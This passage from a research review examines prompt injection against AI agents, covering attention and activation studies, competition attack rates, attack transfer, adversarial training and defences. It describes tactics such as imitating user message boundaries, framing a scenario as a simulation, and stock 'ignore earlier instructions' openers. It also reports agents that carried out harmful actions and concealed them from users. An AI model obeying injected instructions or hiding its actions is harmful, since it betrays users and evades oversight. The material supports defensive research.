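S is the passage, H is the set of chosen heads, |H| is the number of those heads, and a(l, h, i) is the weight that head h in layer l gives to token i.

Suppose the user's request to the email assistant is four tokens long, and one head gives these tokens weights of 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. That head's attention to the request is the sum of these weights, 0.50. If a second head's weights add up to 0.30, the average across the two heads is 0.40. The table continues the example with an email that contains an injected request. All the numbers are invented.

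| Passage | Head 1 | Head 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request, ordinary email | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| User's request, email with an injection | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Injected request | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The result depends on the choice of heads, since other heads might show no change. It also depends on length, because a longer passage has more weights to add up.

### The distraction effect

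Hung and colleagues compared clean and attacked prompts from Open-Prompt-Injection on Llama 3 8B. When the data contained an injection, some attention heads gave much less attention to the original instruction and more to the injected one, which they call the distraction effect. The original instruction also received less total attention under attacks with higher success rates. However, this trend is based on only a few types of attack, which also differ in how much text they add and what it says.

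Most attention heads don't clearly pay less attention to the original instruction when an injection is present. To find those that do, Hung and colleagues told the model to say a random word and gave it 30 harmless sentences, with and without a simple injection. They kept a head only if its attention to the instruction was much lower with the injection than without it, relative to the normal variation in each group. In Llama 3 8B, only about three of the 1,024 heads (0.3%) met this test.

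The focus score is the average attention of these heads to the original instruction, and a low score signals an injection. Hung and colleagues evaluated it with AUROC, the probability that a detector finds a random attacked input more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. On five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, the focus score had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on Open-Prompt-Injection and 0.97 to 0.99 on a second dataset. Averaging over all heads of Llama 3 8B instead of the selected ones gave an AUROC of only 0.82 on the second dataset.

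The heads were found on a toy task and still worked on other data, so the effect is not limited to the sentences used to find it. But these AUROC figures measure how well the detector recognises injections, regardless of whether the model followed them. They are good evidence that injections change attention, but much weaker evidence that this change makes a model obey. The extra attention that *TopicAttack* reported for its gradual attack is also only correlational evidence.

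### Changing the attention weights

Attention to an instruction might cause a model to follow it, or something else, such as the role the model assigns to the text, might increase both attention and compliance. An experimenter can separate these explanations by changing the attention weights without changing the text.

In *IterInject*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared how much attention Qwen3.5-27B gave to successful and failed injections. (This is Zixuan Chen, not the Chen who led the work on TopicAttack.) Of the 90 AgentDojo attacks they analysed, 28 had succeeded, 30 had partly succeeded and 32 had failed. In layers 31 to 47, the successful injections received more attention than the failed ones, mostly in a few heads.

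They then masked the injected text in those layers, setting its attention weights to zero. This reversed the outcome in 9 of the 28 successful attacks (32%). Masking layers 3 to 27 reversed 4 (14%), and masking layers 51 to 63 reversed 3 (11%). The early range contains more layers than the middle one, so the number of layers masked doesn't explain the larger effect in the middle.

The counts are small, though. All three tests used the same 28 attacks, so a comparison should look at which attacks reversed in one test but not another. Even in the clearest case, where the middle layers reversed the same four attacks as the early layers plus five more, an exact test gives p ≈ 0.06. The evidence that the middle layers matter more than the early ones is therefore suggestive at best.

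The other 19 attacks still succeeded even when the injected text was masked in the middle layers. One likely reason is that earlier layers had already copied information from the injected text to other tokens, which were not masked.

Chen and colleagues also raised or lowered the attention to the injected text by smaller amounts. An attention head gives each token a score and converts the scores to weights with an exponential function. Before the head rescales the weights to add up to 1, adding b to a token's score multiplies its weight by e^b, so adding 1 multiplies the weight by about 2.7 and adding 10 multiplies it by about 22,000.

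| Size of the change in score | Successful attacks reversed by lowering it | Failed attacks reversed by raising it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 28 (4%) | 5 of 32 (16%) |
| 2 | 2 of 28 (7%) | 7 of 32 (22%) |
| 5 | 6 of 28 (21%) | 8 of 32 (25%) |
| 10 | 10 of 28 (36%) | 15 of 32 (47%) |

This is the best evidence that attention has some causal effect, because larger changes reversed more outcomes in both directions. It also shows that attention alone isn't enough to make an injection succeed. An increase of 10 would raise an injection's share of a head's attention from 0.1% to about 96%, yet 17 of the 32 failed attacks still failed. Such an extreme change might also disrupt the agent in ways unrelated to the injection. Boosting a harmless passage by the same amount would show how often that happens.

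Chen and colleagues think that the model complies once attention to the injected text crosses a threshold. In support, they found that the model's predictions were confident in the successful and failed attacks but uncertain in the partly successful ones. The results of raising attention in the partly successful attacks support the idea less, because the share that changed rose gradually, from 3% with an increase of 1 to 7%, 23% and 40% with increases of 2, 5 and 10. Each attack could still have its own threshold, but there is no sign of one that applies to all attacks.

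They suggest a defence that lowers attention to untrusted text in these layers. In their test, 18 of the 28 successful attacks still worked under the largest reduction. An assistant also has to read an email to answer it, so the defence might prevent the assistant from using information the user needs.

### Attention without obedience

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studied injections meant to make an assistant store a false memory about its user. In every model where some injections succeeded, they received more attention on average than the ones that failed. With the injected text at the end of the document, average attention in Gemma-4-26B was 0.0008 for successful injections and 0.0005 for failed ones. In Qwen-3.6-35B, the averages were 0.0014 and 0.0008.

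Pulipaka and colleagues also measured the ratio of attention on the injected text to attention on the surrounding document in each layer. The pattern varied with the model's design. Some models alternate between layers that attend only to nearby text and layers that attend to the whole prompt, and in these models the ratio had sharp peaks in the whole-prompt layers. In models whose layers all attend to the whole prompt, the ratio changed more smoothly and separated successful attacks from failed ones in early layers. A defence that targets the layers Chen and colleagues identified in Qwen3.5-27B may therefore miss the relevant layers in another model.

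GPT-OSS-20B attended noticeably to the injected text but never stored the false memory in the small set of cases tested. Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that an attack succeeds only when the model both attends to the injected text and mistakes it for an instruction to act on.

Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, studied students who add instructions to their answers to get better marks from an automatic grader. In a case study with Qwen3-4B, the injected instruction received more attention than the grading rubric. Li and colleagues then tried three defensive instructions and measured attention, averaged over all layers and heads.

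| Defensive instruction | Position | Attention to the defence | Attention to the injected text | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the student's answer as data | Before the answer | 0.073 | 0.0095 | 54.5% |
| Check the answer for adversarial content | After the answer | 0.071 | 0.0151 | about 28% |
| Follow a final constraint on grading | After the answer | about 0.090 | 0.0143 | about 32% |

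The final constraint received the most attention, but the instruction before the answer reduced attention to the injected text much more. Li and colleagues attribute this reduction to the instruction's position and wording. In an ordinary language model, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. An instruction before the answer can therefore affect how the model represents the injected words, while one after the answer can affect only how the model uses those representations later.

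An attention weight measures how much a token contributes to the next step, but not what the token's representation contains. Two injected instructions could therefore receive equal attention even though the model represents one as a command and the other as part of a student's answer.

The reductions in the table are in attention, not attack success, so the study doesn't show which defensive instruction best prevents inflated marks. It is also a single case study, and averaging over every head may hide what a few important heads do, as it did for Hung and colleagues' detector.

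### When changing the model's internal state changes its action

Role probes, such as those of Ye and colleagues, read a token's internal state after a given layer, but they can read information that the model never uses. An experimenter has to change that information to find out whether it affects an action.

In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested models on commands that the user either asks the model to carry out or includes in a note to be summarised. They wrote 1,440 prompts and varied the quotation marks separately from the command's role. They trained a probe on the model's state just before it acted, then tested the probe on prompts that reversed the link between role and quotation marks it had seen in training. The probe distinguished the two roles with an AUROC of 0.924 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.918 in Llama 3.1 8B. A classifier that used only surface features,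 such as length and punctuation, scored 0.508, so those features don't explain the result.

Yu and colleagues then used activation patching, which copies part of an internal state from one run (the donor) to another (the recipient). They made 100 pairs of requests, in which one needed a weather tool and the other a calculator. They also calculated a "role direction", d, from the average difference between the states for commands to carry out and commands to summarise. The patch changed the recipient's state only along that direction:

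h′ = h + d dᵀ(h_D − h)

Here h is the recipient's state, h_D is the donor's state, and d has length 1. The term d dᵀ(h_D − h) is the part of the difference between the two states that lies along d. The table shows how often each patch made Qwen2.5-7B choose the donor's tool.

| Layer | Whole state | Role direction only | Everything except the role direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 12 and 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
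| 18 | 100% | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 100% | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 100% | 98% | 7% |

The probe could already decode the role from layers where the patch had no effect on the choice of tool. So even when a layer clearly represents a role, changing that representation may not change the action.

The experiment provides weaker evidence about whether role controls the action, because the donor and recipient requests in each pair both came from the user and both asked for a tool. Since the role was the same, the direction must also carry other information, probably about which tool to use. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the patch doesn't isolate a change of role.

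In their tests on AgentDojo, the role direction seemed less important. Across 240 attacks in the Slack environment, editing along that direction left Qwen2.5-7B's ASR close to its original 34.6%. They also estimated a direction from the difference between Slack runs where the attack succeeded and runs where it failed, and editing along this direction lowered the ASR to 21.2%. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were similar, with an ASR of 32.5% without an edit, 31.6% with the role direction and 19.5% with the Slack direction. Editing the role direction that a probe finds in simple prompts therefore does not reliably control what an agent does under attack.

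The position of the edit mattered too. In another set of 96 AgentDojo runs, Qwen2.5-7B had an ASR of 84.4% without an edit. Editing the state just before the action lowered it to 31.3%, and editing the injected text itself lowered it to 28.1%. The same edit at a random token lowered it only to 83.3%.

Attention may explain why some edits at later layers worked less well. In runs with three or more steps, the ASR was 38.6% when Yu and colleagues edited a single position at layer 20, but 84.1% at layer 24. Between those layers, attention to the markers around the tool output rose from 0.312 to 0.445. This fits the idea that the model had taken in information from the tool output again by layer 24. Yu and colleagues don't claim to have shown this, because they did not identify which parts of the model caused the difference. Editing the whole tool output at layer 24 brought the ASR over all 96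 runs down to 32.3%, compared with 54.2% for the single position.

### Locating compliance in the layers

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, found a similar delay in a study that mostly used direct injections. The model acted as a customer service agent, and the user tried to make it abandon that role. A probe distinguished attacks from harmless questions with at least 80% accuracy at each of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers.

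Wen and colleagues then took runs in which the model had complied and replaced the state of the last prompt token with the average state from runs in which it had resisted. This had little effect up to layer 18 but reversed 90.5% of the outcomes at layer 24. Replacing only the attention output at layer 24 reversed 21.4%, as did replacing only the output of the feed-forward network (the part that processes each token separately).

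This means attention in layer 24 alone doesn't determine the outcome, but attention in earlier layers may still be essential. In a standard transformer, only attention moves information from one token to another, so any information the last token's state contains about an injection earlier in the prompt must have reached it through attention in some layer. Wen and colleagues think this information builds up over the earlier layers and that layer 24 is a good place to intercept it.

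Wen and colleagues' result seems to conflict with another finding by Chen and colleagues, who swapped internal states between the first and last versions of an injection. The swaps reversed at most 2 of 28 outcomes, and Chen and colleagues concluded that changes in attention mattered more than changes in the states. However, they swapped states between two versions of one attack, while Wen and colleagues inserted a state averaged over many refusals. The two studies also used different models and tasks. The small effect of the swaps therefore doesn't show that internal states are unimportant.

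The evidence is less clear for indirect injections. Wen and colleagues put injected instructions in simulated search results and intervened with the model's average internal state from runs where it had resisted this kind of injection. In the last layer, this reversed 43.3% of the outcomes, but random noise of the same size reversed the same share. In a separate set of 44 successful attacks, using the average state from resisted direct injections at layer 24 reversed 95.5% of the outcomes. A strong refusal state can therefore override an indirect injection, but this doesn't show that the same state normally decides the outcome.

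For agents, replacing the state at a single token worked no better than random noise. On InjecAgent, doing this where Mistral-7B began the attacker's action reversed 28% of outcomes at layer 16, while noise reversed 31%. The method was also much weaker when Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, peaking at 21%. Wen and colleagues suggest that in these settings the model reaches its decision over many generated tokens. If so, a measure based on the last input token, such as the focus score, could miss much of what determines an agent's action.

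### Separate probes for presence and success

In the same agent tests, a probe detected injections in tool outputs with an AUROC of 1.00 from the first layer. A different probe, for distinguishing successful attacks from failed ones, reached at most 0.72 on InjecAgent and 0.54 on AgentDojo. The AgentDojo figure comes from only 24 cases, but the gap between the two probes is large on both benchmarks.

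Training may affect whether a model obeys an injection without changing how easily a probe detects one. Wen and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had not been instruction-tuned. A probe on the first layer of each model separated attacks from ordinary questions perfectly, but the untuned version complied with 65% of the attacks and the tuned version with 28%.

This difference matters for a defence that blocks every document with an injection. Suppose 100 emails contain injected instructions and the assistant would follow the instructions in five of them. Blocking all 100 prevents five attacks but also stops the assistant from completing 95 tasks it would have handled correctly. The ordinary false-positive rate doesn't count those 95 as errors, because the emails do contain injections.

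Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, therefore train one probe to predict whether an injection is present and another to predict whether it will succeed. The system refuses an input only if both predictions are positive. They measure unnecessary refusals with FPR-S, the share of inputs with harmless injections that the defence rejects. FPR-S is 100% in the example above, but would fall to 20% if the second probe allowed 76 of the 95 harmless emails through.

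Both probes use the same measure of attention, which Qin and colleagues calculate separately for each head:

ρ = I / (I + D + ε)

I is the attention to the developer's instruction, D is the attention to the untrusted data, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If a head gives 0.50 to the instruction and 0.30 to the data, ρ is about 0.63. If an injection changes these to 0.20 and 0.60, ρ falls to 0.25. The calculation leaves out the chat template's markers, so attention to them doesn't directly affect the ratio.

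The first probe is trained to distinguish clean inputs from attacked ones, and the second to predict whether the target model followed the injected instruction. Each probe weights the attention heads in its own way and ignores many of them, so a head that reacts to any injection can be useful to the first probe even if it doesn't help predict whether the attack will work. A single attention score with a fixed threshold could not weight the heads differently for the two tasks.

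Qin and colleagues tested the system on four tasks and six open models. They report near-perfect detection of injections and substantially fewer unnecessary refusals. But the system also introduces a new way to fail, because an attack gets through if the second probe wrongly predicts that the model will resist it. A pattern of attention may predict that an injection will succeed before the model responds, but that doesn't prove the pattern causes the success.

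### Which models researchers could inspect

All of this evidence comes from openly available models, including versions of Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi-3, as well as GPT-OSS-20B. Most have fewer than 40 billion parameters. Researchers could run these models and record their attention weights and internal states. Commercial services for models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 return the model's output but not these measurements, so an outsider can't calculate a focus score or mask an injected passage. Hung and colleagues note that a provider could share a summary such as the focus score without revealing everything else.

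It is therefore unknown whether the strongest commercial models resist injections because they pay less attention to them or because they attend to them but represent them as data. Findings from open models may not answer this question, because the relevant layers vary between designs and changing one token has less effect when a model reasons first. The same problem applies to Guo and colleagues' explanation of why text at the end of a document has an advantage, because their clearest evidence comes from GPT-4o, a commercial model. A researcher could test the explanation on an open model by moving an injected instruction from the beginning to the end and measuring attention and ASR. If attention causes the advantage, reducing the extra attention at the end should remove the advantage.

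## What training and permissions still decide

A model may not carry out an injected instruction even when the instruction fits the task, seems to come from someone with authority and is well placed. Training may have made the model less likely to act on such text. The attack may also begin but not finish, because the model lacks the skill or tool to achieve the attacker's goal or because the application blocks the action.

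### The Gray Swan competition

Much of the evidence on trained resistance comes from a public competition that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute and several model developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

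The agent called tools such as email or home automation in 18 scenarios, worked on code in 15, and operated a computer through screenshots in 8. The conversation was already under way, and the participant could fill only one gap in the latest material the agent had received, such as the body of a marketing email, so the injected text always reached the model. The harmful action was always related to the agent's current work. In one scenario, the user asked for urgent emails, and the attacker wanted the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

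Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause. An attacker who sends an email knows much less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They also asked vendors to switch off filters outside the model, and turned off step-by-step reasoning for most models.

The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted in these rates, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Tool-calling agents had the highest average rate, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for computer-use agents and 2.5% for coding agents.

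These rates understate how often the models did something harmful, because most scenarios counted an attack as successful only if the agent also hid the action from the user. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the agent's final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the conditions on the reply in about 53% of those cases, which gives its ASR of 8.5%. Opus 4.5 met the conditions in only 24% of the cases where it carried out the action, so its ASR of 0.5% implies it did so in roughly 2% of attempts. If the action is irreversible, the rate of harmful actions is more relevant than the ASR.

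### Repeated attempts

All of these rates are per attempt, and an attacker may be able to try many times. If every attempt has the same probability of success p, and the result of one attempt doesn't affect the others, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this formula to the competition's lowest and highest rates.

| Attempts | Claude Opus 4.5 (p = 0.5%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (p = 8.5%) |
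|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 58.9% |
| 100 | 39.4% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

If attempts are independent, an attacker would need 8 attempts for a better than even chance of success against Gemini and 139 against Opus 4.5. A low attack success rate would therefore delay a persistent attacker.

Published results suggest that the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n, which treats n attempts as independent, each with success rate p, works fairly well for a few attempts and badly for many. On an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. With p = 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred.

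The formula overestimates the later figure if some scenarios are much harder than others. Suppose attacks never work in half the scenarios and have a 9.4% chance of succeeding per attempt in the other half. The average success rate for one attempt is still 4.7%, but even after hundreds of attempts the attacker succeeds in only half the scenarios.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a test in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios. When the model could reason first, 0.54% of the attempts succeeded. All of these successes (about 15) came from one scenario, where the attacker succeeded 7.5% of the time. If success had been equally likely in every scenario, about nine of them would have had at least one. An average ASR is therefore a poor guide to the risk for a user whose task resembles the vulnerable scenario.

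An outsider who sends hundreds of strange emails to one person would probably attract notice, but a single web page can reach many agents. If 10,000 agents read the page and the ASR is 0.5%, the expected number of successes is 50, whether or not the outcomes are independent. The actual number could be far from 50, because the competition's rate is an average over many texts and the page contains only one. That text might work on most agents built on the same model, or on none. An attacker who can test texts on the same model beforehand can discard the ones that fail.

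### Transfer between models

Dziemian and colleagues tested whether attacks carry over between models by rerunning 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on all 13 of its models and two others. The success rate was 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5, 16% against Gemini 3 Pro, 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% against Qwen3 VL 235B. These rates are higher than the competition's because every attack had already worked on at least one model.

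Attacks transferred far better from resistant models to weaker ones than the other way round. Those that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against every other model, while those that had broken Qwen3 VL succeeded 0% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 1% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from the US government centre that helped with the analysis, also highlights this pattern. A developer who tests a resistant model only with attacks collected from weaker models will overestimate its resistance.

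Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on the most resistant models exploit basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. A simpler explanation for the one-sided pattern is that an attack has to be unusually strong to break Opus 4.5 at all. Only 44 such attacks were available, so it is hard to tell the two explanations apart.

The better evidence for a shared weakness is a group of 63 nearly identical attacks in which one participant presented the agent's situation as a simulation. They worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports that 15% to 50% of attacks in an earlier Gray Swan competition transferred to other models.

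### Capability and resistance

More capable models could be more vulnerable because they are better at completing the attacker's goal, or less vulnerable because they are better at noticing an attack. In BIPIA, the 2023 benchmark, the more capable models had higher ASRs. Dziemian and colleagues found a weak tendency in the opposite direction, with a correlation of −0.31 (p = 0.3) between ASR and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions.

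With 13 models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, which is compatible with anything from a strong protective effect to a modest harmful one. Comparing individual models is more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on GPQA Diamond, but their ASRs were 8.5% and 4.8%. Within the Claude family, the larger models did better, with ASRs of 0.5% for Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability, which seems right for these models.

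### Later rounds and newer models

Gray Swan has since run another round with 28 new scenarios, and its partners selected 1,130 attacks that transferred well between models. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, from July 2026, gives the probability that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
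| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

With a single attempt, the rates were 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include safeguards. That difference would favour the competitors, if anyone. However, Anthropic published the comparison and helped to build the benchmark. After the original competition, Gray Swan also gave each developer the attacks on its own models. Anthropic doesn't state whether it used such data in training, but a developer that did would have an advantage on similar attacks.

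TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the average ASR for indirect injections was 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Luna was the most resistant of the three in these tests, although the gaps were small, and the least resistant to Gray Swan's attacks. Even the ranking of one developer's models can therefore depend on which attacks are used.

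The comparison is also incomplete. VentureBeat found that Google had published no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models by mid-2026, and that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks through connectors to other services. The July table predates OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Anthropic also reports tests of its own models against attackers who refine their texts. The next table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before acting. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in coding and computer use, and 10 in the browser. "Probes" are detectors that inspect tool outputs before the model acts on them. "Auto mode" adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

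| Model | Coding, model alone | Coding, probes | Computer use, model alone | Computer use, probes | Browser, model alone | Browser, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 7.14% | 5.11% | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 0.82% | 0.46% | 29.7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 2.25% | 1.46% | 0.93% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 0.54% | 0.25% | 3.70% | 0% |

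A model's resistance in one setting doesn't reliably predict its resistance in another. Mythos 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark and in computer use, but its ASR in the browser was about 30 times Sonnet 5's. Reasoning also had inconsistent effects, lowering Opus 4.8's ASR in coding from 17.4% to 7.0% but raising it in the browser from 17.8% to 31.5%.

The coding figures may understate how often a determined attacker would succeed, because Gray Swan's software developed those attacks on earlier models and then reused them on the new ones. In the computer use tests, it worked on the test cases directly.

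The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 0% attack success rate in the browser, but only with auto mode on. Even then, the test covered only 129 scenarios, so attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of such scenarios.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which followed in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, but acknowledges that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), from the technology site Digital Matters, says this weakness involves text that users paste into the chat themselves. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists pasted text among the points that need different handling.

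The smaller Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's strongest models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. But it did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, mostly in graphical computer use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026).

### What training for resistance teaches

To train a model in the instruction hierarchy, a developer collects conversations in which a lower-ranked message contains an instruction. The developer pairs each conversation with the response the model should have given, then adjusts the model to make such responses more likely. In some of the conversations, the model should follow the lower-ranked instruction.

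SecAlign, the method behind Meta-SecAlign-70B, also uses the wrong response. Each example has a prompt x that contains an injected instruction, a response y⁺ that answers the user, and a response y⁻ that obeys the injection. Training reduces this loss:

L = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under a fixed copy of the original model, β is a positive constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when y⁺ becomes more likely, or y⁻ less likely, than it was under the original model.

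The loss depends on which response the model prefers, not on why. A model might learn to disregard instructions because they come from tool outputs, or to disregard text that resembles the injections it saw in training. As with the rules for identifying roles that Edelman and colleagues compared, the difference may appear only when someone tries an unfamiliar attack.

Some evidence suggests that models learn to recognise the source. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 resisted most of the attacks in Anthropic's browser tests, which use environments the models never saw in training. The weakness of Opus 5.5 also fits this account. Pasted text carries the user's label, so a model that relied more on labels would get better at resisting injections in tool outputs but worse at resisting those in pasted text. The same change might have had another cause, such as Anthropic training the model to follow its users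 more closely.

Other results suggest that much of the resistance is specific to familiar attacks. Meta-SecAlign-70B resisted injected requests unrelated to the user's task but often followed those close to it. GPT-5.4 ignored a standard injection in AgentDojo's tasks but obeyed the same wording in a README. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that coding agents had the lowest ASR in the competition because the transcripts looked like data from the models' safety training. Opus 5 has the lowest ASR on Gray Swan's later benchmark, yet when Edelman and colleagues imitated the user and the boundaries between messages, it followed the injection about as often as the user's real request.

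The two accounts are compatible if a model has learned to use the source but identifies it by cues that an outsider can copy. Edelman and colleagues' toy model behaved this way after adversarial training. To measure how much a model relies on the source, a developer would have to send the same unfamiliar wordings both as user messages and in tool outputs. A low ASR on known attacks doesn't measure this reliance, and attackers who adapt to a defence generally succeed far more often than fixed tests suggest.

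### Limiting the tools

Permissions work even when training fails, because the application enforces them outside the model. Dziemian and colleagues call for defences of this kind after finding successful attacks on every model they tested.

The simplest limit is to leave out tools that the task doesn't need. An assistant that drafts a reply from one message, without access to the rest of the inbox, can't reveal the other emails, even though the model is just as likely to act on the stranger's request. This removes access to private data, one part of Willison's lethal trifecta. The drawback is that the assistant also can't look up an earlier message when the user needs it for a reply.

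Narrower limits let the assistant do more, but they only work if they match the attack. A rule that lets the assistant write only to people who have already written to the user would stop it from sending data to an unknown address. It wouldn't help in the email example, because the stranger who gets the reply has already written to the user. Limiting the search to earlier messages from the same sender would protect the other emails and still let the assistant follow that conversation.

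For coding agents, a sandbox sets similar limits by restricting which files and network addresses the agent's commands can reach. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic released an open-source sandbox with Opus 5.5, along with a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run. A strict sandbox also blocks ordinary work, such as downloading a package from a site that the developer forgot to allow.

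### Keeping private data away from untrusted text

When a task needs both private data and outside documents, an application can divide the work between two models. One reads a stranger's email but has no tools or private data, and returns only a few fixed fields, such as the sender's name and a proposed meeting time. The other has the user's request and the tools, but sees only those fields from the email.

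This lowers P(read) for the model that could do harm. The first model may still follow the injected instruction, but it can only fill in a field wrongly. The application can reject a value that isn't a date, but it can't easily detect a plausible date that is wrong. If a field holds free text, such as a summary, the injected instruction can pass through it to the second model.

The division reduces usefulness more than a limit on tools usually does. Each request needs extra model calls, and anything in the email that doesn't fit a field is lost, such as its tone or an unexpected question. The design also fails for tasks in which the next step depends on the document's instructions. For example, a coding agent can't follow a setup guide if the model that runs the commands never receives the steps.

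### Asking before consequential actions

Requiring user confirmation leaves the agent's tools in place but pauses the agent before it sends a message, makes a payment or deletes a file. This makes the attacker less likely to succeed once the model has begun to act. If users reject nine out of ten malicious actions, the attack success rate for those actions falls by 90%.

The reduction depends on what the user sees. In the competition, agents often carried out a harmful action and then gave a reply that concealed it, so the agent's own description is a weak basis for approval. The application should show the actual recipient and the full text of the message. Even then, a user may miss one extra sentence in a long message.

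Frequent approval requests also take away much of the benefit of having an agent, and people who approve dozens of harmless actions a day will probably stop reading the requests. An application can limit its requests to actions that are hard to reverse, but this leaves gaps. For example, marking an email as read is easy to undo but could still make someone miss a deadline.

In auto mode, a classifier rather than the user checks the tool calls, so the user gets fewer questions. The probes act earlier, on the incoming text. They lower the chance that the model acts on an injection, and the classifier lowers the chance that it completes the injection's goal. Together they reduced the successful browser attacks on Opus 4.8 from about 406 of 1,290 to one. Two layers that each missed 5% of attacks would have this effect only if their mistakes were independent. An injection that asks for something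 close to the user's task might get past both.

Outside safeguards also vary in effectiveness. In an earlier browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with its old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. In the computer-use tests, the probes reduced Opus 4.8's ASR by only 28%, compared with 70% in coding. The published tables don't show how often the safeguards block legitimate actions.

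## Injected instructions found on the public web

Researchers, competition entrants or attack software wrote the injected text in almost all of these experiments. Several surveys have instead examined instructions that people planted on live websites. These surveys give some idea of how often real attempts suit a task or blend into a page, but most don't show whether any attempt worked.

### Protests and search rankings

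Many of the texts that Fogel and Lisichkin found in their 2025 crawl looked like protests against companies that collect web content without permission. One page had a block of text in font size zero, addressed to several assistants by name. It forbade them to learn from the page, made political statements and demanded impossible calculations. The text fails every part of the CFS model because it is unrelated to summarizing or searching, reads like a rant, and makes so many demands that no single action stands out.

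Fogel and Lisichkin rated another text more highly, a comment at the top of a betting page that told search systems, in English and again in Swedish, to rank the page first for certain queries. The task fit is good because a ranking system does decide which page comes first. Their argument that the position at the top is an advantage is weaker, since simple text extractors drop comments and injections at the start of a document did worst in most later experiments. The comment also opens with a blunt order to ignore earlier instructions, a wording that did badly in controlled tests.

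They ran neither text on a model. Their judgement that most planted instructions would fail was therefore a prediction.

### A scan of 1.2 billion pages

Khodayari and colleagues provide the best test of that prediction. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and checked the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Site operators had planted 81% of them on their own sites, and visitors' comments and posts accounted for only 2%.

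Results from two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387. The table shows what the instructions were for. Some had more than one purpose.

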